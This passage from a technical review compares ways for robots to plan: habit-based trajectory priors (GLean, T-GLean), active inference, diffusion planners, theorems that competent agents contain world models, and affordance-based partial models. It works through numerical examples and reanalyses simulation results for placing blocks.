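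A plan with a single latent variable shows how reaching the goal can conflict with staying close to the prior. Suppose the prior has a centre of 0.8 and a spread of 0.2, and every plan has the same spread. A habitual plan centres the variable at 0.7 and misses the goal with a squared error of 0.05. An unusual plan centres it at 0 and, according to the model, reaches the goal exactly.

| Plan | Centre | KL | Squared goal error | Total, w = 0.01 | Total, w = 0.00001 |
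|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual | 0.7 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| Unusual | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.00008 |

GLean chooses the habitual plan with the larger weight and the unusual plan with the smaller one, switching at a weight of about 0.006. The unusual plan's perfect score depends on an unreliable prediction that the robot will arrive, because the plan places the latent variable four standard deviations from its usual value, where the network has had almost no training. At a low enough weight, GLean has the same weakness as the unrestrained planner that chose a push of 2.

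GLean, however, follows the slope of G, so it can settle on a plan between these two. If the squared goal error is proportional to the square of the centre, rising from zero at a centre of 0 to 0.05 at 0.7, then with w = 0.01 the best centre is 0.44. The squared goal error there is 0.020 and the total is 0.036, which is lower than either total in the table. This compromise is fine for a reach that can end a little to one side, but useless for a grasp, which fails unless the gripper closes on the block.

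The weights 0.01 and 0.00001 are Matsumoto and Tani's "intermediate" and "weak" settings for the lower layer in the fork task. The block task was much more sensitive to the weight, so its weak, intermediate and strong settings ranged only from 0.0004 to 0.002 in the lowest layer. The intermediate setting gave the best plans overall in both tasks, but Matsumoto and Tani could find it only by trial and error, which they call a significant drawback. They also suggest that a robot might plan badly if it used different weights in training and planning, and compare this with athletes who choke under pressure.

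Oyama and colleagues' robot changes the weight while it moves, based on the reconstruction error averaged over the last 100 time steps. When the average is high, the system becomes likely to switch to a low weight, which lets the latent variables follow the sensors. When the average is low, it becomes likely to switch back to a high weight, which holds them to the learned prior. Two separate thresholds keep it from switching back and forth rapidly, and the connection weights do not change. The system responds to a person moving the robot's arms and does not itself plan towards a goal, but a planner could in principle use this error signal to detect when its habits no longer fit. Designers still have to choose the two weights and the thresholds in advance.

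### Active inference that scores action sequences

Many researchers in active inference plan in a different way. Their agent has a list of candidate action sequences, which they call *policies*. It uses a forward model to predict what each policy would lead to, gives each one a score called *expected free energy*, and favours the policies with the lowest scores. In the version that Matsumoto and colleagues describe,

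G(policy) = −(expected information gain) − (expected log preference for the outcomes).

The preference term does the work of a goal. The information term favours policies that would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the world.

GLean's quantity has the same name but includes no policy and no reward for information. If a robot doesn't know which of two closed boxes holds a tool, an agent that scores policies may look inside one before choosing. GLean's planning doesn't favor looking unless the recorded movements included it. However, GLean doesn't have to list every possible policy. With four possible moves, there are 64 policies for three steps and about 2 × 10²⁸ for 47 steps.

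There are other ways to avoid the list. *On Predictive Planning and Counterfactual Learning in Active Inference* (Paul, Isomura and Razi, 2024) reviews methods that search a tree of futures, which limits how far ahead the agent can plan. It instead uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the task, so computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps. In a maze with 900 positions, where the best route takes 47 steps and random moves take about 9,000, the planning agent learned to cross within ten episodes. An agent that learned a direct mapping from positions to actions, without planning, needed more experience but almost no computing to choose its actions. The agent without a planner did better at balancing a pole on a cart, where quick reactions matter more than foresight. However, this kind of dynamic programming works on a table of distinct states, which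 a robot arm with continuous joint angles does not have.

An agent of this family may also not know its own actions. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares agents that know their past actions with agents that must infer them from their observations. For the second kind, a policy includes past actions as well as future ones. As observations come in, the agent discounts policies that would not have produced them and plans with the rest.

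The study put ten agents of each kind in a small T-shaped maze, with four steps per episode and 64 policies. The agents that knew their actions succeeded in nearly every episode from the 33rd onwards, and the others did so from the 36th, with a few more mistakes. This supports the idea, which GLean also relies on, that a planner does not need a record of its own motor commands. It does not show that planning works without a forward model, because both kinds of agent learned how each action changes their position. The maze was also deterministic and fully visible, so the agents could infer their past actions almost perfectly from their observations.

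### T-GLean: goals at every step and planning while acting

GLean computes its plan before the robot moves, and it can represent a goal only as a final state. Matsumoto and colleagues removed both limits in T-GLean.

At every time step, the network in T-GLean also predicts the goal that the current movement will achieve. A goal consists of a category, such as reaching a place or circling an obstacle, plus a number such as the position to reach. The planner compares the predicted goal with the desired one at every step and backpropagates the errors from all steps. Circling has no final state, so GLean could not represent it as a goal. T-GLean can, because every step of the movement can be assigned the goal "circling". For goals that do end, another output estimates the probability that each step is the last, and the robot stops at the most probable one. GLean instead assumes a fixed number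 of steps.

To plan while acting, T-GLean works in a window of 70 steps in its simulated task. The part of the window before the present holds what the robot has sensed, and the part after it holds the plan. The planner minimises one sum over the whole window:

F_plan = free energy of the past + expected free energy of the future.

Minimising the past part finds latent variables that explain the recent sensations, so the plan starts from the robot's actual state rather than the state predicted in the last plan. Minimising the future part steers the rest of the movement towards the goal. After each step, the newest sensation is added to the past and the whole computation runs again. Each step takes 500 rounds of adjustment in simulation and 100 on a physical robot, to keep up with real time. In *Incremental Learning of Goal-Directed Actions in a Dynamic Environment by a Robot*, a follow-up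 on the same humanoid, the controller receives new joint angles about every 100 milliseconds.

This scheme shares the limits of model predictive control. A dropped object, for example, puts the robot in a situation that its recordings do not include. Matsumoto and colleagues leave recovery from failed grasps for future work and expect it may require training on failures.

Habit alone also does not always determine a single plan. The recordings contained a short and a long route around an obstacle to similar positions, so both routes were equally habitual and both reached the goal. The planner chose the short route about half the time. Adding a small penalty for travel time to F_plan raised the share of short plans above 90 per cent. The prior therefore does not remove the need to specify what makes one plan better than another, and a forward-model planner can add the same kind of penalty.

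T-GLean can also infer the goal of a movement it observes, which allows it to recognise what another agent is trying to do. The network adjusts its latent variables until it reproduces the observed movement of an object or agent, without using its own joint angles or being given a desired goal. Because it has learned which goals go with which latent states, it can then output the movement's probable goal and predict how the movement will continue.

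The prior shapes this forecast too. In the simulated task, 25 of the 27 training movements were reaches, so the network predicted a reach before the agent moved. A circling movement looked much like a reach for the first 22 steps, and the network changed its forecast only some time after that, following a spike in free energy. Matsumoto and colleagues also skip the problem of seeing a movement from someone else's viewpoint. Their robot recognises a person's goal only if the person moves the object much as the robot would.

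On the humanoid, T-GLean represented the world with two numbers, the angles of a head that turned to keep the object in the centre of the camera's view, because processing whole images would have been too slow. *Scalable predictive processing framework for multitask caregiving robots* (2025) keeps the same objective, a prediction error plus a weighted KL term, but uses a larger network so that it needs no hand-designed stage to extract features from sensor data.

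### Diffusion planners

A larger body of later work plans by generating whole trajectories, mostly with *diffusion models*, the technique behind many image generators. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) introduced a planner called Diffuser in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. They added random noise to recorded trajectories and trained a network to predict the noise. To plan, Diffuser starts from pure noise, and the network removes it a little at a time until a clean trajectory remains. This trajectory resembles the recorded ones because the network learned to remove noise from them.

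Diffuser steers this process towards a goal by sampling from

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) h(τ),

where τ is a whole trajectory, p(τ) its probability under the learned model and h(τ) a function that is large for trajectories that do what the planner wants. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign turns the product into a sum of two costs, −log p(τ) for being unusual and −log h(τ) for missing the goal. These correspond to the two terms in GLean.

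For a fixed goal, Janner and colleagues overwrite the first and last states with the real start and the desired end after every round of noise removal, much as an image editor fills in the missing middle of a photograph. This amounts to putting infinite weight on the goal. The plan always ends at the goal, even when no recorded movement went near it, and any implausible movement appears in the steps between. Planners can also use a softer weighting h. *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) steers each round of noise removal towards a partly learned, partly hand-written reward, then draws several trajectories and keeps the one that scores best.

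Unlike GLean, Diffuser generates all time steps at once, so errors cannot compound from one prediction to the next. It refines a noisy trajectory directly rather than a small set of latent variables. In each round of refinement, the network uses only neighbouring time steps, so a trajectory can be new as a whole as long as its short stretches resemble the training data. After training only on straight paths, for example, Diffuser produced V-shaped ones by joining two pieces.

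In three simulated mazes, Diffuser scored between 114 and 123, where 100 is the score of a reference expert. The sampling planner MPPI scored between 5 and 33, although it used the simulator's exact dynamics instead of a learned model. MPPI failed because the only reward was hundreds of steps away, and random action sequences seldom reach it. Janner and colleagues also tried Diffuser as the forward model inside planners like MPPI, and it did no better than random. They conclude that Diffuser's advantage comes from combining the model with the planner, not from more accurate predictions. They report that test in a single sentence, but its result would be expected if search favors actions whose results the model overestimates.

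Diffuser generates states and motor commands together by treating actions as extra columns in the trajectory. *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (2022) introduced the Decision Diffuser, which generates only the states and uses a separate inverse model to find the action between each state and the next. GLean makes the same split, which has become common. *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (2026), for example, uses a simple feedback controller for a point moving through a maze and learned inverse models for its simulated walking robots. Large world-action models apply a similar split to video.

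Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained more than 6,000 diffusion models to find out which choices matter, changing one component of their best planner at a time. Generating states alone worked about as well as generating states with actions for a point in a maze. It did much better for a simulated robot arm in a kitchen and a four-legged robot in a maze, which have more joints to control. Lu, Han and colleagues suggest that the joint distribution of states and actions is harder to learn.

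The split does not guarantee success, though. Lu and colleagues collected results from earlier papers in which the Decision Diffuser averaged 3 points on the four-legged tasks and Diffuser averaged 13, while their own planner averaged 83. That planner also used a different network, planned in strides of several time steps, and replaced guidance with selection. It generates many habitual trajectories without using the goal, and a separate learned function then picks the most promising one.

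A planner that generates only states can also generate a movement the robot cannot make. *DDAT* (2025) notes that many systems generate a new trajectory every few steps because generated state sequences may violate the robot's dynamics, and that a learned inverse model may also allow infeasible trajectories. GLean's PID controller cannot prevent this either, because it drives the joints towards whatever angles the plan contains. Only the prior makes it likely that those angles are reachable.

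When the next state depends partly on chance, a planner that chooses states can choose one that no action is guaranteed to reach. *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (2026) notes that the Decision Diffuser outperformed Diffuser in deterministic environments but lost this advantage as randomness was added.

GLean can make the same error, because its latent variables represent everything that varied in the recordings, whether or not the arm controlled it. Suppose the robot sometimes dropped a block beside a disc, and one time in five the block rolled onto it. If the goal puts the block on the disc, the planner can infer the latent values that go with a lucky roll. A one-in-five event has a divergence of ln 5, or about 1.6, which at w = 0.01 adds only 0.016 to the score, so this plan would score better than a careful placement with a squared error of 0.05. The arm would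 carry out the drop as planned, but the block would miss the disc four times out of five. A forward model that predicts the probability of each outcome would give the same drop a one-in-five chance of success.

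## What proofs say about how much of the world an agent must model

GLean never takes an action as input, but it may still contain the knowledge that a forward model would hold. Whether it must is partly a mathematical question. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices alone contain enough information to calculate how the world responds to its actions. This result counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, so a machine could act intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without any internal representation.

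### The 2025 theorem

The theorem concerns an agent in a *controlled Markov process*, a world with a finite number of states where taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability P that does not change over time. The agent sees the state in full, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other, though this may take many attempts. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of P for all states and actions, which makes it a forward model.

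A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which requires the agent to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step or eventually. The number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also include alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its *failure rate*. With δ = 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time on any goal that a perfect agent would reach 60 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how engineers built or trained the agent, except that it always makes the same choice in the same situation. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

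|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a push lands a block on a disc 80 per cent of the time, and an agent with δ = 0.1 is competent up to depth 21, the error is at most 0.13. At depth 201 it is at most 0.04. Greater depth can make up for poor performance. At depth 201, the error is also at most 0.13 for an agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent.

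### Recovering a probability from choices

The proof works by offering the agent a bet. Suppose nobody knows the 80 per cent figure, and the agent receives a goal with two alternatives:

- turn left first, then push the block ten times from the same spot and land it on the disc at most k times;
- turn right first, then push the block ten times from the same spot and land it on the disc more than k times.

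The agent has to bring the block back after each push, which it can always do because every state is reachable and there is no time limit. Success therefore depends only on how many of the ten pushes land, and that number follows the binomial distribution. The agent's first turn commits it to one alternative, and so shows which one it treats as more likely.

| k | Chance of at most k landings | Chance of more than k | A perfect agent turns |
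|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | right |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | right |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | left |

The agent switches at k = 8 out of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.8. An imperfect agent can switch at a slightly wrong k. With δ = 0.5, it can turn right at k = 8, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62, which raises the estimate to 0.9. It cannot turn left at k = 7, because 0.32 is less than half of 0.68. The goal has a depth of 21, with one subgoal for the opening turn and two for each of the 10 pushes. More pushes give a finer estimate.

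Rare events need many more pushes. If the gripper drops the block once in a hundred carries, the chance of no drops in ten carries is 90 per cent. A perfect agent bets on no drops, and so would an agent for which drops never happen, so we cannot tell the two apart from these bets.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals up to a depth of 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.16 for the least experienced agents to 0.03 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply, but the method still worked well on average. Because these agents planned with an explicit learned model, the experiment shows that the method can extract an existing model, but not that an agent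 built without one would acquire one.

### Why goals of depth one reveal nothing

At n = 1 the denominator in the bound is zero, so the bound allows any error. Richens and colleagues proved in a second theorem that even if an agent is perfect at every goal it must meet at the very next step, its choices place no limits on any transition probability. The lack of a useful bound at n = 1 is therefore not a weakness of the first proof.

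When an optimal agent presses one button rather than another to reach a goal in the next step, its choice shows only that the first button is at least as likely to work. Both might work 90 per cent of the time, or both 1 per cent. If every button has the same effect, any choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities are.

A goal's depth is the number of subgoals it contains, however many time steps they take. In Matsumoto and Tani's block task, the arm moves for 80 steps, but the goal specifies only a final arrangement, so its depth is one. Neither theorem settles how much of the world an agent must model to reach such a goal, because the first gives no useful bound at depth one and the second covers only goals due at the next step. Splitting the task into grasping, carrying and placing raises the depth to three, but this hardly helps. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the error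 bound at depth three is 0.5 even if the agent is perfect, so the estimated probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

### Random choices, hidden states and uneven ability

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that make some choices at random. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent could otherwise qualify by guessing. If it tosses a coin between "at most k" and "more than k", it succeeds half the time without knowing anything about the push, and no agent can succeed more than twice as often.

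Cifuentes also proved that the same bound holds when the agent cannot see the full state, even if every state looks identical to it. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually return to the right spot and push, without knowing where it is. It only has to know at the start which alternative is more likely. The goals also refer to the true state, so the agent can reach one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if goals refer to observations instead, and might fail if slowness were penalized. Real robots have deadlines and can break things by moving at random, so this extension covers few of them.

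Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* assumes that the world resets after each episode. This is closer to robot testing, where someone puts the objects back between trials. Under this assumption, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must encode a model of how its observations change. Approximate resets add a small, bounded error.

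The goals can also be much simpler. The ten-push goal includes all 1,024 possible orders of successes and misses, but Cifuentes showed that two alternatives are enough, such as "land seven pushes in a row" and "miss the next push". If a perfect agent prefers seven landings in a row to one miss, but one miss to eight landings in a row, the push must land between 79.7 and 81.2 per cent of the time.

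Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, study agents that are good at some goals and poor at others. They first proved that an imperfect agent whose choice depends only on the current state and goal cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed limit at every goal depth. Small weaknesses compound over repeated steps, so an agent that does one step 95 per cent as well as possible would do only about 8 per cent as well on a goal that repeats the step 50 times. Their method therefore tests one transition at a time instead of requiring the agent to be good at every goal. Each test uses goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, such as a choice between exactly r and exactly r + 1 landings in a set number of pushes. If the agent does well on these goals, the transition's probability can be estimated accurately from its choices, however badly it does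 on other goals.

The table compares the three bounds for the 80 per cent push, with δ = 0.1.

| Result | Maximum error, 10 pushes | Maximum error, 100 pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues: fixed choices, competent at all goals up to the depth | 0.13 | 0.042 |
| Cifuentes: choices may be random | 0.32 | 0.066 |
| Lu, Wu and colleagues: fixed choices, competent at goals about this push | 0.077 | 0.026 |

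Part of the single-transition bound depends on δ and does not shrink with more pushes. Here that part stays at 0.02, so the original bound becomes tighter after about 400 pushes.

The test can confirm that an agent is competent only if the tester knows the true transition probability or has a good estimate of it. Researchers can get this in a simulator or a laboratory, but not in an unfamiliar kitchen. Without this check, the agent's behaviour can be misleading. Lu, Wu and colleagues proved that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, there is always a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

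They tried the method in a simulated 625-cell maze, with agents that planned routes using an incomplete learned model. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agents found both by near-optimal routes. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agents behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The test can therefore separate reliable parts of a model from unreliable ones, although this is easier when it starts from the right answers.

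### Partial models built on affordances

The psychologist James Gibson used the word *affordance* for an action that a situation makes possible. In Khetarpal and colleagues' version, each action has an *intent*, the result it is supposed to have. A pair of state and action is an affordance if the real result comes close enough to the intent. A partial model built on affordances predicts results only for these pairs.

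A smaller model is easier to learn, but it may leave out an action the robot needs. *What can I do here?* (2020) measures *planning loss*, which is how much worse an agent does by planning with its learned model instead of the true one. In a 19 × 19 grid world with only 25 to 200 recorded trajectories, the loss was lowest for a set of affordances of intermediate size. A larger set spread the data too thinly, and a smaller one excluded too many useful actions. Larger sets did better as the data grew. *Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (2021) finds a similar trade-off for actions that last many time steps, such as picking up an object.

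Khetarpal and colleagues adapted the 2025 theorem to this setting, but their result covers only afforded actions. The agent may fall short on some goals, as long as its chance of doing so on each goal is below one half and independent of the others. For example, suppose the agent normally comes within 0.1 of the best possible success probability but misses that standard 5 per cent of the time. With 100 tries per transition, the recovered transition probability is then within about 0.11 of the true value at least 97 per cent of the time.

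They also calculated how much a partial model can shorten a search. If a task needs one particular sequence of five actions and there are 20 actions to choose from at each step, a random search takes 3.2 million tries on average. If the model narrows the choice to four actions per step, it takes 1,024. If the model excludes a necessary action, the search never succeeds. To avoid this, they give excluded actions a small chance of being chosen and adapt that chance to the task. In this example, the expected number of tries would then be at most about 36,000.

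Khetarpal and colleagues used a simulated robot arm with ready-made skills for picking up and placing blocks, and the task was to move the blocks close together. They averaged the results over four runs. A language model served as the forward model, predicting the next state from an action and a text description of the table. The full-model planner searched over all actions. The partial-model planner first asked a language model which actions were possible, based on four written rules, one of which was that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. Each planner was limited to four simulated searches per decision.

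| Test | Full model | Partial model | Partial model given correct affordances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks: average reward found in search | 0 | 3.75 | 5.0 |
| 3 blocks: searches needed to find a reward | more than 4 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 blocks: calls to the language model | 40 | 43.25 | 15.75 |
| 3 blocks: steps to finish the task | more than 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 blocks: steps to finish the task | more than 10 | 5 | not tested |
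| 5 blocks: reward when acting in the simulator | 0.79 | 1.56 | not tested |
| 7 blocks: reward when acting in the simulator | −0.84 | 0.21 | not tested |

The partial model did better at every size because its search was better. It didn't reduce computation, since listing the affordances used up the calls it saved. The results for seven blocks varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.62 around the partial model's average of 0.21. A full model might catch up if it were allowed more than four searches.

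In a separate three-block test, Khetarpal and colleagues replaced the language model's predictions with the simulator itself, which made the forward model perfect, and then varied the accuracy of the affordances. With a limited search budget, errors in the affordances led to catastrophic failures. An action prior carries the same risk when it excludes the push a robot needs.

Both planners predicted the results of proposed actions, so the study supports planning with a forward model that covers fewer actions, but not planning without a forward model. It does not test the theorem, because nobody measured whether these agents met the theorem's standard of competence or tried to recover a model from their choices.

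### Does the theorem rule out planning without a forward model?

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. In their plain-language summary, *General agents need world models*, they go further and claim there is "no capability without understanding". There are two objections to applying this conclusion to a robot that plans like GLean.

An agent need not consult a model that someone else could recover from its behaviour. A robot could choose its moves from a table that lists the right one for every situation and goal. An engineer could calculate the transition probabilities from the table, but the robot would not predict anything. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. Their theorem supports the claim that a general agent's policy must encode knowledge equivalent to a forward model, but leaves open whether the agent must plan with one.

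They reply that an agent without an explicit forward model still has to learn how the world works, so engineers may as well build the model, which they can then plan with and inspect. This is a good argument for a robot meant to handle almost anything. It does not show that searching over actions is the best way to use the knowledge, because a search can choose actions that look good only because the model is wrong.

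*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) gives a stronger answer by considering the agent's memory as well as its choices. It also turns predictions into bets, and proves that an agent with low average losses must keep track of differences that change which bet is best. If its memory doesn't distinguish two situations that call for opposite bets, the agent will lose in one of them. But the tasks in this proof already require the agent to predict the results of its actions. The proof therefore shows that predicting well requires a predictive memory, but not that a planner must simulate each action before moving a block.

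The other objection is that competence at a few goals implies knowledge of only a few transitions. The method can recover the probability that a grasp fails only if the agent can bet sensibly on how many of ten grasps will fail. GLean's 120 recorded movements don't prepare it for such a bet. Checking everything the arm could do would also take up to ten bets for each possible result of each of its roughly 650 billion combinations of posture and action.

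Richens and colleagues reply that their proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and that good average performance was enough in their 20-state world. Those goals must still include bets about every transition to be recovered. Lu, Wu and colleagues' result fits a habitual planner better, because the relevant probabilities can be determined from the planner's choices where it is reliably competent, but may not be elsewhere. The forward model implicit in a trajectory model is limited in the same way, so GLean is compatible with the theorem. But the objection weakens as robots become more general, because a robot that must put any object anywhere needs accurate predictions for far more transitions.

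Some of the theorem's assumptions also fit robots poorly. A robot cannot undo breaking a cup, and wear on its gripper changes the transition probabilities. Even where the assumptions hold, the knowledge that the theorem guarantees may not carry over to a changed world. Suppose a lamp on the gripper always lights up in the same time step as the fingers close. A robot could reach every goal without learning whether the fingers switch on the lamp or the lamp triggers the fingers, because both explanations give the same transition probabilities. If someone disconnected the lamp, the two explanations would lead to different predictions about whether the fingers still close.

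## Simulation experiments that compare the two ways of planning

Matsumoto and Tani tested both methods on the same simulated arm. GLean completed 86 per cent of its block placements and a forward model completed none. How much this counts against forward models depends on why that one failed. Later experiments help to answer this because they add or remove an action prior without changing the rest of the planner.

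### Habit and accuracy on a plane

Matsumoto and Tani first tested GLean by itself on the fork task. They drew the paths with a mouse on a plane one unit wide. Each path had 30 steps, passed the fork at about step 10 and ended in a region at the top left or the bottom right. They trained three networks that differed only in the meta-prior, the weight on departures from habit. Each network then planned ten times for each of 20 new goals inside those two regions.

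| Meta-prior (lower layer) | Departure from the prior (KL) | Path error | Goal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, 0.00001 | 159.1 | 0.062 | 0.000005 |
| Intermediate, 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.034 | 0.000078 |
| Strong, 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.038 | 0.00067 |

Path error measures how far a plan strays from the hand-drawn path to the same goal. The weak network's plans ended closest to their goals, but they were jagged and strayed almost twice as far as the intermediate network's. The strong network's path error differed from the intermediate network's by only one and a half to two standard deviations across runs, but its goal error was about nine times as large.

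Matsumoto and Tani describe the goal error as a final distance, but a distance of 0.00067 would be too small to see on a plot, and they say their plots show the strong network failing to reach its goals well. The figures are probably squared distances, which would make the typical misses about 0.002 for the weak network, 0.009 for the intermediate one and 0.026 for the strong one. If so, the weak network came closer to its goals than the intermediate one by less than 1 per cent of the plane's width, and its paths were much worse.

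Matsumoto and Tani also started each of the three networks from the latent state of a single training path that went left, and let it generate the rest of the path 60 times. The weak network went left 57 per cent of the time, the intermediate one 70 per cent and the strong one every time. The strong network had largely memorised its training data, as Ahmadi and Tani's network did with digits at a high weight. Without any starting information, the networks went left 38, 47 and 55 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent in the training data. A fair coin tossed 60 times will usually land heads between 37 and 63 per cent of the time, so these shares do not show a difference between the networks.

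The intermediate network failed on ten goals between the two trained regions. Its plans turned left at the fork, towards the familiar region, instead of going straight on. Matsumoto and Tani had drawn ten paths that did go straight, so the movement was possible in the plane, but the learned prior made it less likely. They give no result for the weak network on these goals. With its looser prior, it might have been able to plan a straight route, but along a path for which the model had almost no data.

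Networks handle new goals more easily when the gaps between training goals are smaller. In the T-GLean study, Matsumoto and colleagues simulated an agent that starts at the bottom of a square one unit wide, passes an obstacle on the left or right and stops at a goal on a line 0.6 units long. They made training sets with 4, 7, 13 and 25 goals on that line, trained five networks on each set from different random starting weights, and tested every network on ten new goals. Performance was stable from seven training goals upwards. If the goals were evenly spaced, seven would lie 0.1 apart and four would lie 0.2 apart. Each result averages over five networks, so a lucky training run would affect it less than the fork results, which come from one network per setting.

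Another training set mixed 25 reaches with one clockwise and one counter-clockwise circuit of the obstacle. On ten new goals, the agent missed by about 3 per cent of the length of the goal line, and its circuits differed from the recorded ones by about 3 per cent of the range of the data. The agent can't sense the obstacle and avoids it only because the recorded paths did, so if the obstacle were moved, the agent would tend to drive into it.

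Matsumoto and colleagues tested the travel-time cost with three networks and 1,000 plans for each of four new goals. The cost raised the share of short plans, defined as those of 41 steps or fewer, from about half to more than 90 per cent. The time saved was modest, since in their example the short route takes 39 steps and the long one 44.

In another T-GLean test, the network observed an agent that circled one way, then the other, then headed for a goal. The network identified each new goal, though its predictions of the path became unstable towards the end. None of the T-GLean tests included a forward model.

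### Grasping and placing blocks

In the arm task, Matsumoto and Tani held back 20 movements from training and had each planner work out how to get from the start of each movement to its goal. The simulated arm carried out each finished plan without replanning, and a trial succeeded if the released block overlapped the disc. This criterion is generous, because the block and the disc are both 5 cm across and a block almost 5 cm off centre could still pass.

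The two planners compared with GLean used the same kind of recurrent network, with 60 deterministic units. The *stochastic initial state* model has random variables only at the first time step, and the rest of the movement follows from that step. The forward model has no random variables. It predicts the next gripper and block coordinates from the current ones and the joint positions.

| Planner | Path error | Success | 95% interval, 200 trials | 95% interval, 20 trials | Placing error in successful trials |
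|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLean, weak meta-prior | 0.039 | 51.5% | 45–58% | 31–71% | 1.7 cm |
| GLean, intermediate | 0.023 | 86.0% | 81–90% | 65–95% | 1.5 cm |
| GLean, strong | 0.024 | 60.5% | 54–67% | 39–79% | 2.0 cm |
| Initial-state model | 0.026 | 68.0% | 61–74% | 46–84% | 2.0 cm |
| Forward model | 0.150 | 0% | 0–2% | 0–16% | none |

The table gives two intervals, both calculated from the published success rates by Wilson's method, because it isn't clear how many independent trials there were. GLean and the initial-state model each planned ten times for each of the 20 goals, for 200 attempts. But the ten plans for a goal share one arrangement of blocks and one trained network, so all ten may fail if the arrangement is difficult. The 200 attempts are therefore equivalent to somewhere between 20 and 200 independent trials. The forward model is deterministic and would produce the same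 plans if repeated, so its count is 20.

GLean's lead over the forward model holds whether the data count as 200 independent trials or only 20. Its 18-point lead over the initial-state model is less secure, because the margin of error is about 8 points for 200 independent trials but about 25 for 20. GLean's 86 per cent is also the best result from three settings, and Matsumoto and Tani identified the best setting on the same 20 goals they used for the comparison. At the other two settings, GLean did worse than the initial-state model. The margins of error also leave out chance variation in training, which could shift any of these figures.

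The useful range of the meta-prior was narrow. Halving the weight from 0.0008 to 0.0004 lowered GLean's success rate by 34 points, and raising it to 0.002 lowered it by 25. The average path error barely reflected the second drop, differing by only 0.001 between the intermediate and strong settings. Success depends on where the gripper is when it closes, midway through the movement, and an average over 80 steps can hide a miss at that moment. The weak setting's plans had the smallest predicted goal error of the three, but its successful placements were less accurate than the intermediate network's, probably because a block that the gripper picks up off centre also lands off centre.

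### Why the forward model failed

Matsumoto and Tani checked whether the forward model was bad at prediction. They gave all three models the recorded movements and compared their errors in predicting one step ahead. The errors were 0.0086 for GLean, 0.0107 for the initial-state model and 0.0119 for the forward model, which are similar enough to rule out that the forward model had learned nothing. But the check covers only single steps along familiar movements, while a search makes 80 predictions in a row for movements that may be unfamiliar.

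They blame the search, which had no learned prior to stop it from combining joint positions arbitrarily. Their results only partly fit this explanation. If the search had exploited the model's errors, its plans would have had a low *predicted* goal error. But even by the model's own predictions, the goal error of its plans was about 100 times GLean's. The search seems to have got stuck before it found even a plan that wrongly appeared to reach the goal. They could have distinguished between these two explanations by scoring the recorded movements with the forward model's cost, as in *Search or Scoring?*.

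Some features of the comparison were fair to the forward model. It had the same data, the same type of network and the same number of deterministic units as GLean, and working in joint positions spared it from learning how torques move the arm. Other features counted against it:

- A sequence of joint positions can jump by any amount from one step to the next, whereas torques can move an arm only so far in one step. Nothing in the search discouraged such jumps.
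- It had no smoothness cost, although Kawato and colleagues had included one in their forward-model planner three decades earlier.
- It did not replan during the movement, which is how most forward-model planners limit their errors.
- Its network was small, and Matsumoto and Tani did not try a larger one or a sampling search.

The experiment is good evidence that a small forward model with an unrestrained search can fail completely where a trajectory model of similar size succeeds. It doesn't show whether the failure came from using a forward model or from searching without a prior, because GLean differed from the baseline in both respects. Matsumoto and Tani recognise this, and suggest in their discussion that a planner with a learned model could avoid faulty plans if a separately learned policy gave it an action prior.

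### Forward models with an action prior

*Model-Based Offline Planning* (Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, 2020), published three months after the GLean paper, describes a planner of this kind. A network trained to imitate the recorded actions proposes each step, the planner adds noise to get variations, and an ensemble of forward models predicts where each variation leads. A third network estimates the reward beyond the planning horizon. On simulated robots, the planner outperformed the behaviour in its training data with as few as 5,000 recorded steps, about half as many as in the block task. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold say that with more data, versions without the imitation network could also reach goals. That would make the imitation network, which acts as a prior, most useful when there is little data, the situation GLean was meant for.

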